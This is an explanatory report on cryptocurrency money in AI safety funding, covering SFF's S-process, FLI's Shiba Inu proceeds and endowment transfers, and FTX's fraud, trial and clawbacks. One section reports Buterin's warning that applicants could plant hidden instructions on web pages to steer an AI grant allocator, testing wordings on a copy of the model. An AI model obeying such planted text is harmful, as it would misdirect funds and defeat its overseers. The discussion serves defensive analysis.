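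A committee that averaged the scores would have put Z last. Under the S-process, Z gets the most money because one person is very enthusiastic about it. SFF wants this, since unusual projects often have one strong supporter and several doubters. The drawback is that one enthusiast can direct money to a bad project by mistake, or to a friend's project.

The real process works in much smaller steps. The funders also score the recommenders, so the algorithm lets recommenders whose choices a funder trusts allocate more money. The recommenders meet to debate the applicants and may change their scores. Like quadratic funding, the process uses a formula to turn many people's preferences into a budget. But quadratic funding needs safeguards against thousands of strangers, while SFF knows who its recommenders are. SFF has not published a side-by-side test like Optimism's, so the evidence for its process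 is the judgement of the people who use it.

### When an AI holds the money

Recommenders' time is scarce, and AI can read far more proposals than they can. In July 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch had its AI assess 18 AI safety funding proposals. It estimated how likely each project was, with and without the donation, to persuade an outside organisation to act on its work by the end of 2028. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* reports that a $1 million grant would raise the chance from 39 to 70 per cent for ControlAI, which campaigns among politicians, while $589,000 would raise it only from 46 to 49 per cent for the research group Timaeus. An employee of the company wrote the post, and nobody can check the forecasts until the end of 2028.

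Comparing the two cases is a sensible way to avoid the problem with the marketing campaign, because a donor wants to know what the donation would change. But the AI read about 39 web pages for each proposal, and applicants could write pages to influence it.

Buterin had warned about this in September 2025, after a security researcher showed that a malicious calendar invitation could get ChatGPT to leak someone's private email. He expected that if an AI decided who got funding, people would plant hidden instructions to send them the money in as many places as they could. Relying on a single AI makes this easy, because an attacker can try different wordings on a copy of the same model until one works.

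Buterin's alternative was an open market to which anyone can bring a model. Anyone can also demand a spot check of a model's decision, which a human jury then judges. If a model handles 1,000 grants and is tricked on 100 of them, a jury that checks 20 at random has about a 12 per cent chance of missing every bad one. Challenges from people who have noticed something odd should lower that chance. Buterin had already supported a similar trial, called Deep Funding, in which models competed to divide $250,000 among the software projects that Ethereum depends on, and jurors' comparisons were used to decide which models to follow.

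The jury has to be able to recognise a bad decision. A jury can reasonably be expected to do this for software grants, but it is much less certain for work that only a more capable AI understands. Jurors can also be bribed, so the problems of collusion and secret ballots arise again.

Some evidence looks more favourable to letting a single AI decide. *DAO-AI* (2025) describes an AI agent that read 3,382 past DAO proposals and voted with the final result 92.5 per cent of the time, against 76.6 per cent for the average human voter. But many of these votes were very one-sided, and an agent that approved anything routine might do nearly as well. The people who wrote the proposals were also not trying to fool the agent.

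### Asking the public about AI

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. One team, Inclusive.AI, came from the University of Illinois and sought the views of people whom technology companies rarely consult. Participants discussed a question about AI and then voted on it with tokens. The researchers compared voting methods, including quadratic voting, and ways of distributing the tokens.

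OpenAI set up a team in January 2024 to build on the ten projects. In August 2025 it published the results of asking about 1,000 people how its models should behave, and it changed some of its guidelines as a result. This was a consultation, so OpenAI decided what to do with the answers. The DAO tools had made it easier for people to state their preferences, but had not given them the unusual power that DAO voters have, which is control of the treasury.

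The former Arbitrum worker thinks AI companies should go further. Changing Arbitrum's constitution takes 37 days and votes from at least 4.5 per cent of the tokens, while ordinary decisions take 27 days and at least 3 per cent. Anthropic, the essay points out, can change the constitution it wrote for its Claude models at any time. A public waiting period is a good idea that an AI company could adopt immediately. But the essay also describes an Arbitrum spending proposal that, in the writer's view, passed because its backers owned the tokens, despite the slow and public process.

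### Does the market crowd out politics?

Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado, thinks the problem is the design itself. In *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance* (2021), he argues that these systems can only take account of what has a price. A blockchain records how many tokens an account has, but not whether a person is behind it, so power goes to wealth. Companies work in a similar way, but governments tax them, regulate pollution and protect workers. A DAO meant to work without governments has no higher authority to correct it. Schneider admires much of what cryptoeconomics has achieved, and he wants it to operate within a political system, for example by organising projects as cooperatives.

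The evidence on his side is strong. Token votes did become concentrated, quadratic rules failed without a way to verify people's identities, and Ethereum's community rescued The DAO's investors through public argument. Even the successful trials involved a good deal of politics. Gitcoin's organisers vet the projects, and SFF's recommenders argue with one another before the algorithm runs.

He may be too pessimistic about what people do with these tools. Merk's ethnography of one such group, *The unusual DAO* (2024), found that a DAO could also be a trusted community. Politics isn't always better at noticing what markets miss. Hanson's original complaint was that elected governments adopt policies that well-informed people already know are harmful. Optimism's market did at least bring in hundreds of people the council would never have heard from.

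Governing AI makes some of these problems worse. Futarchy needs a result that can be measured afterwards, and no one could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Markets could still forecast smaller things, such as the number of serious AI incidents next year, but a policy can reduce those incidents without reducing the risk of extinction. Voting systems that depend on counting people will also work less well as AI gets better at impersonating them. In Optimism's trial, more than nine in ten sign-ups were already suspected bots.

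Delays and spot checks carry over better because they assume very little about the people or machines they restrain. A company could publish a change to its model's guidelines weeks before it took effect, and let an outside jury examine a random sample of an AI's decisions. These measures don't need a token, but they do need somebody with the authority to say no, and a company would have to agree to give that authority to people it doesn't employ.

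## Financial filings: how much cryptocurrency money reached AI safety

People who grew rich from cryptocurrency have also given money to AI safety, and charities' accounts document those gifts better than archives document the movement of ideas. American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which shows their income, spending, assets and grants. The public copy leaves out donors' names, so the public can usually identify a donor only if the donor or the charity announces the gift.

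A charity records a gift of tokens at the market price on the day they arrive, as it would for shares, but the amount it can spend depends on what buyers later pay. The two figures are usually close for ether or bitcoin, because traders exchange billions of dollars' worth every day and a sale of $1 million hardly affects the price. For an obscure token, the figures can be very far apart.

### The gifts

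This table leaves out small donations and the gifts of FTX, which court records cover.

| Donor | Recipient | Form | Year | Stated value | Value realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb | MIRI | XRP | about 2014 | about $500,000 | no figure |
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | MIRI | Ether | 2017 | $1.01M | no figure |
| Vitalik Buterin | MIRI | Ether | 2017 | $764,000 | no figure |
| Jaan Tallinn | Faculty AI | 350 ether | 2018 | $434,000 | no figure |
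| Jaan Tallinn | Faculty AI | 50 bitcoin | 2020 | $316,000 | no figure |
| Ben Delo | MIRI | Ordinary money | 2020 | $1.46M | $1.46M |
| The anonymous investor of 2017 | MIRI | MKR | 2021 | $15.6M | no figure |
| Vitalik Buterin | MIRI | 1,050 ether | 2021 | $4.4M | no figure |
| Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute | Shiba Inu | 2021 | $665.8M | about $500M |
| Vitalik Buterin | Lightcone Infrastructure | no figure | 2023 | $1M | no figure |
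| Jed McCaleb | Lightcone Infrastructure | no figure | 2023 | $1M | no figure |

The Shiba Inu gift makes up about 95 per cent of the total, even at the lower value. The rest of the table adds up to roughly $26 million over ten years, about half of what Tallinn gave in 2024.

That smaller sum still mattered to MIRI. McCaleb gave XRP, the currency of his Ripple network, when MIRI was very small. The anonymous investor gave MKR, the voting token of MakerDAO, a DAO that issues a coin meant to stay worth one dollar. The investor let MIRI spend up to $2.5 million of the gift in each year to 2024 and the rest in 2025, so part of MIRI's budget was settled before FTX collapsed.

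Delo co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. He gave his $1.46 million through Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which combined it with $6.24 million from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. A tally that credits the whole grant to Open Philanthropy would omit Delo's cryptocurrency money.

The table includes Tallinn's two gifts because he made them in cryptocurrency, but leaves out his yearly grants because they came from a mix of cryptocurrency and other wealth. Fortune (2020) cited an estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019, after investing his Skype money in other European start-ups. That amount could cover 17 years of grants at the 2024 level, although the estimate may already include some cryptocurrency.

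### Macroscopic

Macroscopic makes its grants in ordinary currency rather than cryptocurrency, and gave away about $30 million in 2025. It began in Switzerland as the Center on Emerging Risk Research and later used the name Polaris Ventures. Much of its money seems to have come from FTT, FTX's own token, which an early FTX employee acquired cheaply and set aside for charity. FTT lost nearly all its value in November 2022, so the charity must have sold most of its holding before then to have this much left.

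Macroscopic's grants therefore count as crypto-derived, and they are separate from those made by FTX's own philanthropic arm. Counting only token donations, or only FTX's grants, would leave Macroscopic out.

### How the Future of Life Institute got its tokens

Shiba Inu is a joke currency named after a breed of dog. Its anonymous developers sent half of all the coins to Buterin's public address without asking him. They wanted to take the coins out of circulation and assumed he would leave them alone. By May 2021 speculation had made his coins worth billions of dollars on paper.

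Buterin gave some of them to a COVID relief fund in India, and the price fell by more than a third within a day. He then destroyed 90 per cent of the rest. He said the last tenth would go to a charity that also worked to prevent large-scale loss of life, but with a longer-term outlook. The Future of Life Institute received it.

The gift was worth about $665.8 million at market prices. This fits the tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which show $670.5 million of contributions in 2021, leaving less than $5 million from all other donors. The Institute's revenue from 2014 to 2020 totaled $13.5 million, and it paid no salaries in 2020.

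The Institute got about $500 million for the coins. In 2026, Buterin recalled that he had expected it to get between $10 million and $25 million, and he also criticised its later work.

### Why the price was a poor guide

A token's price comes from the latest trades, which may involve only a tiny part of the supply. Valuing a huge holding at that price assumes that buyers would pay the same for all of it.

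Much of the early trading in tokens like Shiba Inu took place in liquidity pools, smart contracts that hold two currencies and exchange one for the other. If a pool holds 1 million tokens and $100,000, the price is 10 cents. The contract keeps the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars constant after every trade, in this case at 100 billion. At that price, someone who owns 9 million tokens appears to have $900,000.

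If she sells them all at once, the pool will contain 10 million tokens. It will keep $10,000, since 10 million × 10,000 is 100 billion, and she will get the other $90,000. In general, someone who sells *d* tokens into a pool of *x* tokens gets *x* / (*x* + *d*) of the stated value of the tokens sold. Here that is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

Buterin's estimate of $10 million to $25 million was 1.5 to 3.8 per cent of the stated value. In this model, a seller would get that fraction by selling 26 to 66 times as many tokens as the pool held. He had good reason to be pessimistic, because he had just seen how a smaller market shock affected the price.

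The owner could earn much more if she can wait. Suppose she sells 900,000 tokens at a time, and new buyers bring the pool back to its starting point after each sale. Each sale earns about $47,400, so ten sales earn $474,000, more than five times what she would have got by selling everything at once. This depends entirely on the new buyers, and nobody can know in advance whether they will come.

Large exchanges began to offer Shiba Inu in 2021, which opened the market to many more people. The price fell over the summer, then climbed in October to several times its level at the time of the gift. An owner who sold during the summer would have got much less than the stated value, while one who sold in October could have got more. The yearly returns don't show when the Institute sold.

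Speculators paid the $500 million for coins in a currency that had started as a joke, and many who bought near the October peak later lost most of their money. The Institute's income came partly from other people's losses, as with FTX, although FTX's customers had not agreed to take the risk.

### Checking the $500 million

The returns offer a rough check on Buterin's figure. Besides the contributions, ProPublica shows losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022. The 2021 loss is why the Institute's total revenue that year, $549.5 million, was lower than its contributions.

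If the whole 2021 loss came from the tokens, the Institute sold them for about $542 million. If the 2022 loss did too, the total is about $452 million. Some of the 2022 loss probably came from shares, since the Institute was investing the proceeds by then and stock markets fell sharply that year. Buterin's figure of $500 million lies between the two estimates.

By the end of 2022 the sale was over. Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* puts its remaining digital assets at $28,400.

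### What happened in 2022

The Institute began 2022 with $537.1 million and ended it with $11.6 million.

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of 2022 | 537.1 |
| Donations, interest and dividends | +4.4 |
| Losses on investments | −150.8 |
| Grants to other charities | −372.7 |
| Its own programmes and administration | −6.3 |
| Net assets at the end of 2022 | 11.6 |

The losses are larger than the $90.0 million in the tax return because the return leaves out falls in the value of unsold investments. The grants are harder to explain from what the Institute told the public at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes $4.4 million spent on its own activities and a selection of grants worth $3.7 million. It mentions a major restructuring but doesn't say that hundreds of millions of dollars had moved to other organisations.

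Two of those organisations are easy to identify. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a fundraising site's profile drawn from tax returns, lists a grant of $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation and one of $25,025,000 to establish the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora labels both grants 2025, but the recipients' own returns, which the data site Siviq republishes, date them to 2022. The Future of Life Foundation spent nothing in 2022 and kept the money for work beginning in 2023.

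Together they received $187.6 million, about half of the grants. Blockchain News' *Future of Life Institute's $368 Million Fund Allocation* (2025) repeats a claim by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt that the Institute sent $368 million to three related organisations between 11 and 30 December 2022. If she is right, a third organisation received about $180 million.

Her total fits the Institute's accounts well, but Blockchain News is a poor source. Its article also links the news to small movements in the prices of AI-themed tokens, without evidence that one caused the other. Kindora's list contains no grant of about $180 million. The Institute's full return for 2022 should settle the matter, because charities must name any American organisation they grant more than $5,000.

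### The Lightcone Foundation

The Lightcone Foundation mainly makes grants and has an address in Sparks, Nevada. It is not Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates LessWrong. In 2022 the Foundation's board had four members, all of whom were also on the board of the Future of Life Institute: Max Tegmark, the physicist who is the Institute's president; Anthony Aguirre, its executive director; Meia Chita-Tegmark, its treasurer and Tegmark's wife; and Tallinn.

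The Foundation's return doesn't name Buterin, but the amounts leave little doubt that its money came from his gift. The return lists $162,587,667 from a related organisation, exactly the amount of the Institute's grant. The Institute had $2.4 million before Buterin's gift, received less than $5 million from other donors in 2021, and took in only $21,898 in donations in 2022. Even if it had passed all of that money to the Foundation, more than 95 per cent of the founding grant would still have come from Buterin's coins or from investing the proceeds.

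The Foundation therefore holds a large part of what remains of the gift, but no longer in Shiba Inu. About $112.6 million of the founding grant arrived as publicly traded securities. At the end of 2022, the Foundation had $129.5 million in such securities, $11.6 million in stakes in private companies and $6.5 million in hedge funds. A crash in token prices would hurt it much less than it would have hurt the Institute in 2021.

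Its assets have since grown from $147.7 million at the end of 2022 to $174.4 million, according to Kindora, although the Foundation gave away about $46 million in between. The Institute added $6.5 million, and American share prices rose by more than 20 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, which could account for most of the rest of the growth.

### An endowment that looks like a donor

The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show contributions of $45,234,659. The Lightcone Foundation gave $45,197,838 of this and provided 99 per cent of the year's revenue. All other contributions came to $36,821.

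The 99 per cent came from money the Institute had moved out in 2022, not from a new patron or another gift by Buterin. The transfers back began earlier. Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* record gifts of investments worth $4.25 million in 2023 and $21.05 million in 2024, and Kindora lists grants of exactly those amounts from the Foundation. Over three years, about $70.5 million came back to the Institute this way.

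The Institute's finances page discloses part of the arrangement. It says that new and individual donors gave $85,000 in 2024, that the endowment covered the rest of the Institute's spending, and that Buterin has no role in its decisions. But the page doesn't say that the endowment is in a separate charity, and the Institute's tax return reports the transfers as contributions from related organisations.

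The Institute depends heavily on these transfers. At the end of 2025 it had net assets of $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks at that year's rate of spending. This is less dangerous than it would be for a charity with an unrelated donor, because the four people who ran the Lightcone Foundation in 2022 can be expected to keep paying. The Institute's independence from donors depends on the Foundation's investments and the choices of a very small board.

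### How much of it went to AI safety

The gift turned a group that relied mainly on volunteers into one with 29 employees by 2024. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities, $5.8 million on marketing and communications and $5.0 million on payroll. Its lobbying spending rose from about $89,000 in 2021 to $401,000 in 2024, or 2.3 per cent of that year's total, according to Siviq.

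Some of the money clearly went to AI safety. In 2022 the Institute named eight doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher working on existential risk from AI as its first Vitalik Buterin Fellows. It also gave $450,000 that year to an AI policy training programme at Berkeley. In 2024 it gave $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and $365,000 for work with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

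Other grants had different purposes, since the Institute also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. One of the largest in 2022, $1.1 million, went to a project that conserves species by sequencing and storing their genomes. Others paid for studies of the climate and food shortages that could follow a nuclear war. Counting everything as AI safety money would overstate the field's income, but a total limited to technical research would leave out much of the Institute's work on AI policy.

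Improve the News, a news project that Tegmark started, is harder to classify. Kindora lists grants to it from the Institute and the Lightcone Foundation that total about $16.3 million. Its supporters could reasonably say that a better-informed society will handle AI better, but by that argument almost any journalism would count as AI safety.

Donor-advised funds can also make money hard to trace. These are accounts at a public charity whose holder recommends where the money goes. In 2022 the Lightcone Foundation put $10 million into one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and it later sent the same charity another $10.75 million. Lightcone's tax return lists a completed grant as soon as the money enters the account, but the money may stay there for years before it pays for anything.

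### Weiss-Blatt's map

Weiss-Blatt, whom Fortune (2025) describes as a tech-culture scholar, has for years traced who funds groups that warn about AI. She earlier estimated that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried had together spent more than $1 billion on the risk that AI might destroy humanity. The total on her October 2026 map is $2.879 billion.

The share that came from cryptocurrency depends on whose money counts.

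| Money counted as cryptocurrency's | Amount | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute and related bodies | $486.2M | 17% |
| The same, plus Macroscopic's $112.4M | $598.6M | 21% |
| The same, plus SFF's $216M | $814.6M | 28% |

The 21 per cent figure is the most defensible. Macroscopic belongs in the count if its money did come from FTT. SFF's money comes from mixed sources, so its 7.5 per cent of the map should be listed separately. The 28 per cent figure counts all the money from Skype as cryptocurrency money, and the 17 per cent figure leaves out Macroscopic. None of the three includes FTX's grants.

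These percentages look more exact than they are, because the map adds together transfers, projections and spending. The transfers are easiest to see in the Institute's accounts. In 2022 it sent $162.6 million to the Lightcone Foundation. In 2025 the Foundation sent $45.2 million back, and the Institute gave $26.7 million to other charities. Adding the three gives $234.5 million, although only $26.7 million of that reached other charities.

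Projections cause a different problem, because donors can change their plans, and a bad year in the stock market often forces them to. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 was only what it expected to give. If $500 million of the map's total were money that donors only expected to give, removing it would raise the Institute's share from 17 to 20 per cent with no change in the Institute's spending.

The Institute's $486.2 million is close to what the sale of its coins raised, but much more than it has visibly spent. Its expenses from 2021 to 2025 were about $475 million, including $368 million that Weiss-Blatt says it moved in December 2022 and $6.5 million that it later gave the Lightcone Foundation. Without those transfers, its expenses were about $100 million. The Foundation's grants to outside organisations add about $29 million, including the money in donor-advised funds.

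So roughly $130 million has gone to the Institute's own work or to other organisations. Using that figure in place of the $486.2 million would cut the Institute's share of the map to about 5 per cent. That share is too low, because it leaves out anything spent by the Future of Life Foundation or by the possible third recipient. It also corrects the figure for only one donor, when some of the others' money may be equally unspent. Still, the answer depends heavily on whether one counts money held or money spent.

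Comparing grants within a single year avoids most of these problems. Manifund's funders gave about $566 million in 2025. Macroscopic's $30 million and the Institute's $26.7 million would make up about 10 per cent of that, and adding SFF's $35 million would raise the share to 15 or 16 per cent. If Manifund's total leaves out the Institute's grants, including them hardly changes these shares.

Even 10 per cent is probably a little high, since some of the Institute's grants went to other causes and a few may have gone to its sister organisations. Figures for a single year can also be misleading, because the Institute and its related bodies have been slowly spending a 2021 gift of memecoins that brought in about as much as all of Manifund's funders gave in 2025.

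## Court and bankruptcy records: FTX's gifts, its Anthropic stake and the recovery of money

The Future of Life Institute could keep what it made from its Shiba Inu coins because nobody else had a claim to them. Groups that accepted money from the exchange FTX were in a much weaker position because FTX had been spending its customers' deposits. When it went bankrupt in November 2022, its new managers had to recover as much as they could for those customers, including from charities. People also had to explain under oath, in the trial and the bankruptcy, where the money had come from, which rarely happens with charitable gifts.

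### Earning to give

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, is the son of two Stanford law professors and studied physics at MIT. According to the launch post of the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making fund he later paid for, he set out at 20 to "earn to give", which meant making as much money as he could and giving it all to charity. Effective altruists were recommending this to some graduates at the time, reasoning that a trader who gives away $300,000 a year might pay for three or four charity workers, while someone who takes a charity job adds only one person's work. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, suggested the idea to Bankman-Fried over lunch in 2012, and Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street.

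He left in 2017, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Its early business was arbitrage. If a bitcoin cost $10,000 in America and $11,000 in Japan, Alameda could buy one, sell it in Japan and keep $1,000, less fees, though moving the money was difficult. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. Much of the early staff came from the effective altruism movement, as did lenders such as Jaan Tallinn, who supplied ether. Alameda could borrow more than most new trading firms partly because its lenders shared its founders' aims.

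In the spring of 2018 Mac Aulay and about half the staff left after a dispute over risk and poor record-keeping, and lenders took back much of their money. Bankman-Fried stayed and opened FTX the following year.

Bankman-Fried's ideas about charity encouraged him to take risks. People spending money on themselves have good reason to be cautious, because a second million dollars does less for them than the first. A donor who wants to save lives may value the thousandth life as much as the first, and can reasonably accept larger gambles. Bankman-Fried took this reasoning to an extreme. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend, testified that he would accept a coin flip that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it more than twice as good. If heads made the world 2.1 times as good, each flip would improve the average outcome by 5 per cent. Ten flips in a row would improve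 it by 63 per cent, but the world would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them.

Ellison also said he thought that utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on well-being, had failed to justify rules against lying and stealing. She told the jury that working for him had made her more willing to lie and steal, as Parker (2026) recounted for the federal appeals court in New York in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. She had a reason to blame him, because she was a cooperating witness hoping for a lighter sentence. But he had defended much the same gamble in a public interview in early 2022, when he had nothing to gain from sounding reckless.

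### The Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion. Its aim was to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and its interests included AI safety, engineered pandemics, economic growth and effective altruism itself. Nick Beckstead, previously at Open Philanthropy, ran it with Leopold Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money. The launch post named three other major donors to FTX's foundation, all of whom later pleaded guilty to fraud: Ellison, FTX's co-founder Gary Wang and its head of engineering, Nishad Singh.

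The fund was unusually fast. It gave applicants three weeks and received about 1,700 applications. At an hour per application, its team of four would have needed more than ten full working weeks to read them all.

The Future Fund also let other people give its money away. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, a companion post, describes a first group of 21 part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, most of whom could spend between $250,000 and a few million dollars over about six months. The fund hoped they would find good people it had never heard of. Like a recommender in Tallinn's S-process, an enthusiastic regrantor could back a project that a committee would reject. The scheme also spread FTX's money among many small recipients, some of them individuals without a lawyer or savings.

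By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. By November its commitments had reached about $160 million, according to a summary of the staff's resignation letter, but FTX never paid some of that money.

The share that went to AI safety is harder to establish, because the fund's categories don't match the usual definition of the field. Grants to four recipients give a minimum of roughly 11 per cent of the $160 million. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received $6.5 million from FTX. Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, received $5 million, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, received nearly as much. The Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, received $1.25 million. FTX also gave $26.8 million to Effective Ventures, the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers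 charity 80,000 Hours. Including that money raises the share to about 28 per cent, but much of Effective Ventures' work had nothing to do with AI. Counting the dozens of small grants to individual AI researchers would increase either figure.

The fund's public grant list also changed over time. A commenter on the launch post noticed that a $470,000 grant to the training programme Charity Entrepreneurship was on the website on 31 August 2022 but later disappeared, and asked what had happened to it.

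In September 2022 the fund announced its largest experiment in AI, a prize for arguments that would change its mind. The staff published their estimates, including a 20 per cent chance that AI would match humans at nearly all work by 2043, and a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI if such systems were built. Anyone who moved an estimate far enough could win a prize, with up to $1.5 million for the biggest shifts. This was a sensible use of the money, since a fund that put the danger at 2 per cent would spend very differently from one that put it at 50. But the staff were also the judges, and a correct argument could fail to persuade them. FTX collapsed before the December deadline. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes.

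### From a customer's deposit to a grant

Customers had to send FTX money before they could buy bitcoin there. For a long time, many customers' dollars went to a bank account belonging to North Dimension, an Alameda subsidiary, because FTX had trouble opening its own accounts. A customer who sent $1,000 this way saw a $1,000 balance on FTX's website, but Alameda held the dollars. Bankman-Fried repeatedly told the public that FTX kept customers' money safe and didn't invest it.

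Alameda had a second way to reach customers' money. Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written special privileges into FTX's code that let Alameda run a negative balance and, in practice, withdraw without limit. Its line of credit was $65 billion. When ordinary traders borrowed too much, FTX automatically sold their holdings, but Alameda could keep withdrawing money, most of which belonged to other customers.

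As cryptocurrency prices fell, Alameda's net assets dropped from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders asked for their money back. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' deposits. He also had her send one lender a false balance sheet that made Alameda look richer. Customers' money also went into investments, property, celebrity endorsements and political donations.

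On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on a leaked Alameda balance sheet. Much of the firm's wealth was FTT, FTX's own token, which it couldn't sell in large amounts without destroying the price. Customers rushed to withdraw, the price of FTT collapsed, and FTX ran out of money. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, about $8 billion short of what it owed customers.

The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that they could no longer process grants and that many promised payments would probably never arrive. They also said they had fundamental doubts about the honesty of the business that had paid for their work.

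### The verdict and what followed

The trial began in October 2023. Prosecutors relied heavily on Ellison, Wang and Singh, all of whom hoped for lighter sentences. A secret recording of a staff meeting, made during the collapse and before Ellison had any deal with prosecutors, supported their account. Christian Drappi, an Alameda engineer, testified about the meeting, where employees asked who had decided to repay Alameda's loans with customers' money and Ellison said it was Sam. FTX's former general counsel, Can Sun, testified that Bankman-Fried had asked him for legal justifications for the missing money and was "not surprised at all" to hear that the facts supported none of them.

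Bankman-Fried told the jury that he had made mistakes but defrauded nobody, and that he had believed Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by about $10 billion. The jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion.

Bankman-Fried mainly argued on appeal that the investments were good, so customers would have got their money back in time. Kaplan had stopped him from showing the jury how much the investments had risen in value. On 12 June 2026 the appeals court upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture. Parker wrote that the fraud happened as soon as the money went to Alameda, even if Bankman-Fried sincerely meant to return it. A year earlier, in *Kousisis v. United States*, the Supreme Court had held that prosecutors need not prove that a fraudster wanted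 his victims to lose money. The cryptocurrency critic Molly White also argued that it doesn't matter whether the investments paid off if he lied to get the money.

The same reasoning applies to his donations. Someone who takes $1,000 from a neighbour by promising to keep it in a safe, then gives it to a hospital, has defrauded the neighbour even if the hospital is a good one and he later repays the money from his wages.

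According to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), the estate had paid 105 per cent of customers' accepted claims after a fifth round of payments that began in July 2026. But the court fixed each claim in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022, when a bitcoin was worth about $16,900. A customer with one bitcoin on FTX has therefore received about $17,700, while a bitcoin cost nearly $59,000 in late November 2026. The payouts don't prove that FTX was solvent in 2022, because the estate's assets rose in value while the claims stayed fixed.

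Bankman-Fried has also sought a new trial and a pardon. Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried* records that in April 2026 he asked to withdraw a motion for a new trial that he had written himself, saying he didn't expect a fair hearing from Kaplan. Kaplan denied the motion. Grinstein (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon*, reported that he applied for a presidential pardon in June. Hoffman (2026), in *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn 'Captain Ahab' Judge*, pointed out that he had chosen a category meant for people who have already served their sentences. A president can ignore such categories, so the choice may not affect the outcome.

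On 10 September Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take his case. The petition raises two issues, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*: whether prosecutors in this kind of fraud case may show the jury what victims lost, and whether the Constitution allows such a severe fine. The government's reply was due on 16 November. By early December 2026, neither the Court nor the White House had announced a decision, and he remained in prison.

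### How a clawback works

The forfeiture is part of Bankman-Fried's punishment in the criminal case. The bankruptcy estate, the legal body that holds what is left of FTX, has separate powers to recover money FTX paid to others. Such a recovery is called a clawback. American law offers two main routes to one, and neither requires the recipient to have done anything wrong.

Under the preference rule, if a firm that can't pay everybody settles one creditor's existing debt in the 90 days before it files for bankruptcy, the estate can often take the money back and share it among all creditors. For FTX, the 90 days began on 13 August 2022. The period is a year for insiders, such as directors and their relatives. A creditor can defend itself by showing, for instance, that the payment was an ordinary one on normal business terms.

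The fraudulent transfer rule covers payments that harmed creditors as a whole, whether or not the firm owed the money. Under federal law it reaches back two years, to November 2020 in this case, and the estate can often use state laws that reach back four. The estate can win by showing that the firm intended to cheat its creditors. It can also win without proving intent, for what lawyers call constructive fraud, if the firm was insolvent and received much less than the payment was worth. A recipient that acted in good faith can keep the money to the extent that it gave the firm something of value in return.

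Charities are vulnerable under the second rule because a gift brings the giver little in return. Congress gave them some protection in 1998, after bankruptcy trustees had tried to recover members' donations from churches. That protection doesn't cover donations by companies or cases of intentional fraud, and it generally covers a person's donations only up to 15 per cent of their yearly income.

Take a small AI safety group that FTX promised $600,000 in June 2022. An FTX company paid the whole sum on 1 September, 71 days before the bankruptcy, and the group had spent half of it on salaries by the time FTX collapsed.

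The group could argue that the June promise was a binding contract, so the payment settled a real debt, which the law counts as giving value. But the payment came within the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, so the estate could attack it as a preference, since the group had received every dollar it was owed while customers couldn't withdraw theirs. If the group replied that the promise was only a gift, there would be no debt and no preference, but the group would have given nothing for the money, which is what the estate needs for constructive fraud. If FTX had paid in July, outside the 90 days, the contract argument would have been much stronger, unless the estate could also cancel the June promise as fraudulent.

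Good faith would save the group little money. If it had thanked FTX on its website and a court valued that publicity at $20,000, the group would still owe $580,000 and have only $300,000 in the bank. It would do better if FTX had paid a separate foundation that then paid the group. A second recipient can keep the money if it gave value to whoever passed it on, acted in good faith and didn't know the original payment could be challenged. A year of promised research might count as value to a research foundation, even though it was worth nothing to FTX's customers.

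Settling is usually sensible. If a trial would cost the group $150,000 in legal fees and it had a 30 per cent chance of winning, fighting would cost it about $556,000 on average. Returning half the grant and paying $90,000 in fees would cost $390,000. Settling also saves the estate money. The estate had only two years from the bankruptcy to bring most of its claims, so it had to deal with many recipients at once.

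### What the AI safety groups paid back

| Recipient | FTX money at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8M | Agreed to pay the estate the full amount |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5M | Estate sought its records in 2023; no figure for any repayment |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | nearly $5M | Returned about half |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25M | Said in November 2022 that it would return the money |

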